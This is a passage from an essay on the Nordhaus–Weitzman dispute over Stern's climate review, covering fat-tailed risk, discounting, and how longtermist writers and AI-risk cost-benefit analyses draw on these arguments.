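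Nordhaus then asked how fat the tail must be to make expected marginal utility infinite. He assumed that for consumption c close to zero, the probability density is proportional to c^k. Marginal utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption, is c^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. Its average is finite as long as η is less than 1 + k. Weitzman's result holds for any positive η because he put the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes consumption close to zero far more likely. Much of the dispute depends on this choice, which data on ordinary growth cannot settle.

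To estimate the tail exponent, Nordhaus looked at economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person had fallen by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods he examined. The exponent was about 4.2 for all these disasters, and 2.4 for those in which output fell by more than 70%. He concluded that with an exponent of 3, only an η of at least 4 would produce an infinite result, and an η that high implies more risk aversion than economists normally observe.

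That threshold is too high by one. The exponents he estimated describe the cumulative probability of a fall, which is proportional to c^(k+1), so they already include the extra one. The threshold for η is therefore 3 when the exponent is 3, and 2.4 for the worst disasters. The usual η of 2 is still below both thresholds, but the η of 3 in one of Nordhaus's own 2007 model runs is not. The estimate for the worst disasters has a margin of 0.75 either way.

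A more basic problem with the comparison is that when one country's economy collapsed, the rest of the world could still trade with it and send aid. Nordhaus considered the cases useful because they show how societies respond to extreme stress, and he doubted that climate change could match the economic damage of the Second World War. His view may be reasonable for warming of 3°C, but it is little help in judging what 10°C would do.

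Nordhaus also proposed an upper limit on climate sensitivity, using Antarctic ice cores that record carbon dioxide and temperature over 400,000 years. Carbon dioxide causes warming, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so simply comparing the two overstates climate sensitivity and gives an upper limit. He put this limit at about 12°C, which is enough to remove the infinity from Weitzman's result if there is a limit to how far consumption can fall at that temperature.

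His most useful objection for policy was that the theorem does not include any policies. A risk can have an infinite expected cost and still give us no reason to act if nothing we do would change the worst outcomes. The case for emission cuts depends on how much of the tail risk they remove and at what price.

### Weitzman's answer

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepted that nobody would pay an infinite amount. He argued that economists could easily remove the infinity by setting a floor on consumption or a cap on temperature, but that a very large number would replace it, and its size would depend on exactly where they set the limit. He was right on this narrower point, at least when knowledge is as limited as in the three-observation case.

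Weitzman later gave a rough example of such a number. Americans typically value a statistical life at about $10 million, or some 200 years of average income. At that rate, each person should be willing to pay about ten years' income to avoid a one-in-20 chance that warming ends humanity. He admitted that the calculation had serious flaws. Among other things, it ignores the centuries before the disaster, which would lower the figure, and the difference between one person's death and everyone's, which would raise it.

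Weitzman also showed that the chance of very high climate sensitivity depends heavily on the shape of the distribution's tail. He fitted a fat-tailed and a normal distribution to climate sensitivity, each with a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 6°C was 6% with the fat tail and 2% with the normal one. The chance of exceeding 10°C was 1.4% with the fat tail and less than one in a million with the normal one. We can't determine which curve to use from data in the middle of the range.

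Weitzman said that if the two cases were equally likely, policy should lean towards the fat tail because its consequences are so much worse. He used the same reasoning in averaging discount rates, where the more consequential case dominates. This reasoning is sensible for insuring a house, but applied without limit it lets whoever proposes the worst tail determine policy, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example.

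Nordhaus had objected that averaging the extreme percentiles of temperature estimates from separate studies exaggerates the risk of extreme warming, because combining independent studies should narrow the range. Weitzman agreed in principle but said that even a 2% chance, instead of 5%, would disturb him.

Weitzman made a more important concession about damages. He noted that in the standard formula, 10°C of warming destroys only 19% of output. If that happened in two centuries, after growth of 2% a year, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. With damages that mild, even a fat tail of temperatures hardly affects the result. His case therefore depends on damages rising more steeply with temperature, as well as on the fat tail. He had good reason to think they would, citing an estimate that after 11–12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live where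 heat and humidity could at times kill a person within about six hours.

Tests in climate models support a moderate version of Weitzman's claim. Dietz (2011), in *High Impact, Low Probability*, put fat-tailed distributions for climate sensitivity and economic costs into a climate model. The estimated welfare loss depended strongly on the tail, but time preference still mattered under some plausible assumptions. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributed around half or more of the expected loss to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less. He added that most risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are equally unlikely in any one year.

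Weitzman's view of waiting changed more than his view of the tail. In 2007 he thought governments could reconsider in a decade or two. By 2009 he stressed that about 35% of any carbon dioxide we add remains in the air after 100 years and 20% after 1,000, so a late warning might be of little use. In *Climate Change*, an essay adapted from their 2015 book *Climate Shock*, Wagner and Weitzman called "wait and see" nothing but "willful blindness".

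### Extreme warming in later assessments

Climate scientists have since narrowed the estimated range of climate sensitivity. In 2007, the IPCC gave a likely range of 2–4.5°C and no upper limit for the very likely range. Its 2021 assessment, the most recent full one, gave a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C, which implies roughly a 5% chance of more than 5°C. Across the 22 studies that Weitzman used, the median estimate of the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded was 6.4°C.

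Feedbacks magnify the change at the top of the range. Applying Weitzman's correction for released carbon to 5°C gives about 6.9°C, compared with the 11.5°C he obtained from 7°C. His estimate of a 5% chance of more than 10°C now looks much too high.

The same is true of the 3% in his 2007 review. The 2021 assessment gives a very likely range of 3.3–5.7°C above the late nineteenth century for 2081–2100, even in its scenario with very high emissions. Weitzman counted only warming beyond what had already happened, and he averaged over scenarios that mostly had lower emissions.

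These figures weaken his estimates more than his reasoning. The IPCC has only medium confidence in the 5°C limit, and a 90% range does not determine how quickly the probability falls above 5°C. A better estimate of temperature also does not establish how much damage 6°C or 7°C of warming would do.

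## How writers on existential risk and longtermism use the two reviews

Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They are a central concern of longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Writers on existential risk and longtermism cite the 2007 reviews mainly on discounting. On catastrophe, they more often cite Weitzman's earlier or later papers.

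### Discounting goods and discounting lives

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses discounting in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk. He argues that economic growth is no reason to discount the loss of humanity's future. Growth is a reason to discount future money, because an extra £100 helps rich people less than poor ones, but this reasoning doesn't apply to survival.

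The algebra bears this out. Let u(c) be the welfare in a year of life at consumption c, and u′(c) the value of an extra unit of consumption. In the money of date t, a year of life is worth u(cₜ)/u′(cₜ). The discount factor that converts this into today's money is exp(−δt)·u′(cₜ)/u′(c₀). Multiplying the two gives

exp(−δt)·u(cₜ)/u′(c₀)

The term u′(cₜ), which produces ηg in the Ramsey equation, has cancelled. Richer people get less from an extra pound, so they would pay more to stay alive. These two effects offset each other exactly, and lives are therefore discounted only at δ.

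If welfare per year stays constant, the years after the next 200 account for exp(−200δ) of the total weight, which is 82% at Stern's δ of 0.1% and 5% at Nordhaus's 1.5%. In Nordhaus's third model run, a high η cancelled the effect of Stern's δ on the carbon price, but a high η does not change these shares.

The distinction also matters for ordinary climate policy. In *Philosophy protects the climate* (2025), the philosopher John Broome notes that deaths make up more than half of the harm in the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of the social cost of carbon. Christian Tarsney went further in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* (2017), arguing that climate policy should do without a discount rate because it is such a poor guide to the concerns behind it.

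Nordhaus's argument from the return on capital is also weaker when the risk is human extinction. An investment returning 6% may compensate our descendants for a flooded coast, but if humanity has died out, there will be no one to compensate. Investing now and spending the proceeds on prevention later might still be better, but only if the danger also comes later.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves quotes both 2007 reviews in *Discounting for climate change*. Nordhaus had called the discount rate on goods a "positive concept", meaning a fact that economists can observe. Greaves answers that a rate for judging policy is a claim about what society ought to do. Market returns can show that another investment would be better than a climate project, but not that consuming the money now would be better. A society that saves too little may have to choose between the project and consuming the money now.

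Greaves also answers the complaint, made in both reviews, that Stern was imposing his own ethics on the public. She argues that the way people discount their own later welfare does not show how a government should treat the welfare of people born later. She adds that a government may be a trustee for the unborn as well as an agent of today's voters, and that a report like Stern's contributes to democratic debate without overriding it.

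Broome is harsher. He writes that Nordhaus and Weitzman took their values from market preferences without noticing that this is itself an ethical theory, and a poor one here because future generations do not trade in present markets. He is right about future generations, but it is unfair to say that Nordhaus overlooked the ethics. Nordhaus's review set out several ethical rules that compete with Stern's, and its argument about opportunity cost does not depend on anyone's preferences being right.

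Some arguments for a zero δ are stronger than the intuition that dates don't matter. Greaves gives one in which a woman, Sarah, could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else's would change. Her living in the next century seems plainly the better outcome, yet it can rank as worse if δ is positive.

A low δ alone is not enough to make extinction a loss on the scale longtermists have in mind. The standard formula takes the number of future people as given, but extinction reduces that number to zero, and Greaves leaves population ethics aside. Broome points out that many people think it is good to make people happy but neutral to create happy people. On that view, the absence of later generations is not a loss in itself, and the 82% figure is no reason to prevent it. Longtermists therefore also need the premise that it is good for future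 people to exist, which neither Nordhaus nor Weitzman was arguing about.

Other philosophers have tried to defend a positive δ. Nordhaus wrote in his 2007 review that Stern's impartiality came from the "British utilitarian tradition". Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, replies that John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference. But Mogensen thinks philosophers who reject it have overlooked partiality. Parents may care more about their children than about strangers, and perhaps more about grandchildren than about remote descendants. If humanity may reason this way too, it may give each later generation somewhat less weight.

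This justifies much less discounting than Nordhaus used. Mogensen argues that we may favour one living person over 500 distant descendants only if we would also favour that person over 500 living strangers. (If no living human counts as a stranger to humanity, we can imagine discovering such strangers on another planet.) He concludes that, leaving aside the risk of extinction, the weight on future welfare should plausibly never fall below 1/500. At a δ of 1.5%, the weight falls below that level after a little over four centuries and reaches about one in three million after a thousand years.

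At a constant 1.5% discount rate, an endless future of constant welfare is worth about 67 years of the present, whereas with the floor, a million years of it is worth at least 2,000 present years. Partiality of this kind can support a positive δ for the next few centuries and still leave most of the total value in the far future.

Some comparisons avoid the dispute. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord observes that the value of preventing extinction is usually extremely sensitive to δ, and looks for choices where it is not. Suppose one policy removes a 1% chance of extinction in 2100 and another prevents a permanent 1% loss of welfare from the same date. Each is worth 1% of all discounted welfare after 2100, so δ cancels when we compare them. It still affects how much we should pay for either policy.

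### Stern's 0.1% as an estimate of extinction risk

Stern's 0.1% yearly risk of extinction comes to about 9.5% over a century. In his 2007 review, Nordhaus called the yearly figure "only vaguely justified" but treated it as just a rate close to zero.

In 2016 the annual report of the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation concerned with worldwide catastrophes, used the Stern Review's 0.1% annual risk of extinction to calculate that the average American was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. *The Atlantic* repeated the comparison, then corrected its article after the Global Priorities Project, which had worked on the report, explained that the 0.1% was a modelling assumption.

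The correction was needed because the comparison with car crashes depends entirely on a number that hardly affected Stern's own conclusions and that he had little reason to estimate carefully.

Writers still cite the figure as an estimate. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does so and notes that the figure implies barely a 90% chance of survival. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and many longtermists belong to it.) The post replies to the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that a high risk of extinction is a problem for longtermism.

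His reasoning is easiest to see with a constant risk. If humanity gains v for each century it survives and faces a chance r of extinction in each century, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. Removing all the risk from this century, but none from later ones, would raise that value to v/r. The gain is v, the value of a single century, whatever the size of r. If r is 9.5%, the expected value rises from about 9.5v to about 10.5v.

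If the annual risk of extinction is high and never falls, preventing extinction in any one year is less valuable, because humanity's expected future is shorter. A permanent reduction in the risk is worth far more, since halving a constant risk of 0.1% a year doubles humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to 2,000. Stern held the rate fixed, while writers on existential risk treat it as something policy can change. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six, higher than Stern's figure implies, but expects it to fall sharply if humanity gets through the present period.

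*The discount rate is not zero*, another forum post, disputes that hope, arguing that old dangers linger, new ones keep appearing, and dangerous technologies become cheaper. It assumes a long-run risk of one in 10,000 a year that we cannot alter, and calculates that humanity can expect another 8,200 years and about a trillion people, a much shorter future than longtermists commonly suppose.

A commenter answered that civilization might become very safe within a few centuries, and that the post's argument requires near certainty that it won't. The commenter cited "a classic paper" by Weitzman for the principle that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates over long periods. The discussion under the post shows that this is *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, from 1998, nine years before the review. Greaves also credits the idea to Weitzman's papers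 of 1998 and 2001. Weitzman's 2007 review applied it to the gap between Stern's discount rate and the rates his critics used.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at one in 10,000 a year and a 10% chance that it settles at one in a million. Humanity's expected future is then

0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 109,000 years

More than nine tenths of this comes from the less likely case. Averaging is better justified here than in the dispute over interest rates, because the average of two survival probabilities is the overall probability of survival. In the interest rate dispute, averaging future values instead of present values reverses the result. But the answer here depends heavily on how likely we think the safest future is, and we have no record from which to estimate that.

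### Fat tails and tiny probabilities

Weitzman worked on the same subject as writers on existential risk before most of them cited him. His 2009 paper on the dismal theorem takes its definition of a catastrophe from *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) by Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar. Posner defined it as a very unlikely event whose harm would be so great and sudden that it seemed to break with everything before it. He thought that the low and often unknown probabilities of such events, among them bioterrorism and abrupt warming, "baffle" attempts at a rational response. Weitzman took up Posner's question and tried to work out the best response under standard expected-utility theory. He took the mathematics of fat tails from other sources.

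The same paper contains Weitzman's estimate of a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming. To illustrate his objection to the averaging behind this estimate, Nordhaus imagined two studies of the same quantity, one with 10 observations and one with 10,000. Averaging their upper limits gives 0.36, nearly all of it from the small, uninformative study, whereas pooling the data gives 0.02.

Longtermist writers on climate relied more on a later and milder figure, the roughly 10% chance of more than 6°C in Wagner and Weitzman's 2015 book *Climate Shock*. By 2021 many effective altruists believed this number, but in *Good news on climate change*, published that year, Johannes Ackva and John Halstead argued that it was out of date. They put the chance well below 1% under current policies. Their correction is about temperature and leaves open how likely lesser warming is to cause a disaster in other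 ways, such as through war.

A deeper objection is that tiny chances of vast losses would determine every choice. Nordhaus gives the example of a building code that keeps houses away from an earthquake fault. Planning for the worst earthquake in a century might require a distance of 100 metres. If planning for ever rarer earthquakes hardly changes the distance, the tail can be ignored. If the distance grows without limit, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000 and beyond, no best policy exists. Nordhaus calls this strong tail dominance, and the dismal theorem implies it when losses have no limit.

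Philosophers call a similar problem fanaticism. A theory is fanatical if it implies that we should give up any certain benefit, however large, for any chance, however small, of a large enough one. Maximizing expected value has this implication whenever value has no upper limit. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that fanaticism is hard to avoid. It seems reasonable to exchange a certain good for a 99.9% chance of something vastly better, and then to make the same kind of exchange again. After 10,000 exchanges, the chance of getting anything is about one in 22,000. To avoid fanaticism, we must refuse one of the exchanges, however large the prize, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

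Nordhaus's hair trigger is often the first example of this kind that economists meet, but its extravagant payment came from the near-zero δ rather than from a small probability. The 10% chance of a loss is high by insurance standards.

Any constant positive δ limits fanaticism about the future, as long as yearly welfare does not keep growing. At Stern's rate of 0.1%, the whole future is worth 1,000 years of the present, so reducing the risk of immediate extinction by one in a billion is worth about half a minute of humanity's current welfare. That rate still produces the hair trigger, but it rules out the worst of fanaticism. A δ of zero removes the limit, and so does Mogensen's floor of 1/500, unless the chance of extinction itself limits the value of the future.

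Discounting cannot limit the dismal theorem in the same way, because an infinite loss remains infinite after discounting. Weitzman's floor under consumption does limit it. The floor resembles the philosophers' proposal to cap value and has the same drawback. Once a loss is close to the cap, making it a billion times larger barely affects the decision. This is especially awkward for longtermists, whose case depends on the difference between a disaster that kills most people and one that leaves no descendants.

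### Artificial intelligence and ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Neither economist had much to say about AI. Nordhaus's 2010 paper on tail events, which is separate from his review, ends by listing exotic possibilities, including asteroids and "robotic enslavement", and more mundane ones, including earthquakes and financial meltdowns. He gives no probabilities and uses the list only to show that tail events deserve attention outside climate policy.

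In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones applies the same tools to AI. He considers a technology that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the wealth it has gained. Jones values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption.

When η is 1, welfare per person after T years is 6 + 0.1T, measured in years of initial consumption. Another year adds 0.1 to welfare but puts 1% of it at risk, so society should stop when

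0.1 = 0.01 × (6 + 0.1T)

The solution is to stop after 40 years. By then, people are 55 times richer if humanity survives, and the cumulative chance of extinction is about one in three. When η is 2, the same reasoning gives a stopping time of four or five years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%.

This reverses the role that η played in the dispute over Stern, where a high η favoured waiting because extra wealth would mean little to rich descendants. In Jones's model, a high η favours caution because extra wealth is what society stands to gain by risking extinction. An economist who uses Nordhaus's η of 2 to justify modest emission cuts should therefore be much less willing to gamble on AI than one who uses Stern's η of 1. However, Jones finds that if AI also lengthens lives, people may accept far greater risks even at a high η, since additional years do not lose their value as additional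 goods do.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones values a statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's American output per head. How much to spend on prevention also depends on how far the money lowers the risk, which Nordhaus found the dismal theorem left out. In most of the cases he examines, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even with no weight on future generations.

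Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue more broadly in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of present citizens, already supports spending far more than governments do on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. As a rough illustration, in a country of 330 million people, reducing the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points saves 330,000 lives on average. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should rely on this argument in politics, because voters would not accept the much larger sacrifices that longtermism might require.

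Broome objects to this valuation because a person's willingness to pay for safety reflects how much money they have as well as how much they value their life. In the Environmental Protection Agency's version of the method, an American life is worth 35 times as much as a Bangladeshi one. The argument still works for a rich country protecting its own citizens, whatever the answer to this objection, but a poor country using the same method would find much less spending worthwhile against the same danger.

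The argument is strongest for near-term dangers. Even at Nordhaus's δ of 1.5%, a life lost in ten years counts 86% as much as one lost today, so his discounting hardly weakens the case for preventing a pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade. A life lost in two centuries counts only 5% as much. Weitzman's most extreme warming would come after everyone now alive has died, so preventing it has no value in a calculation limited to present citizens.
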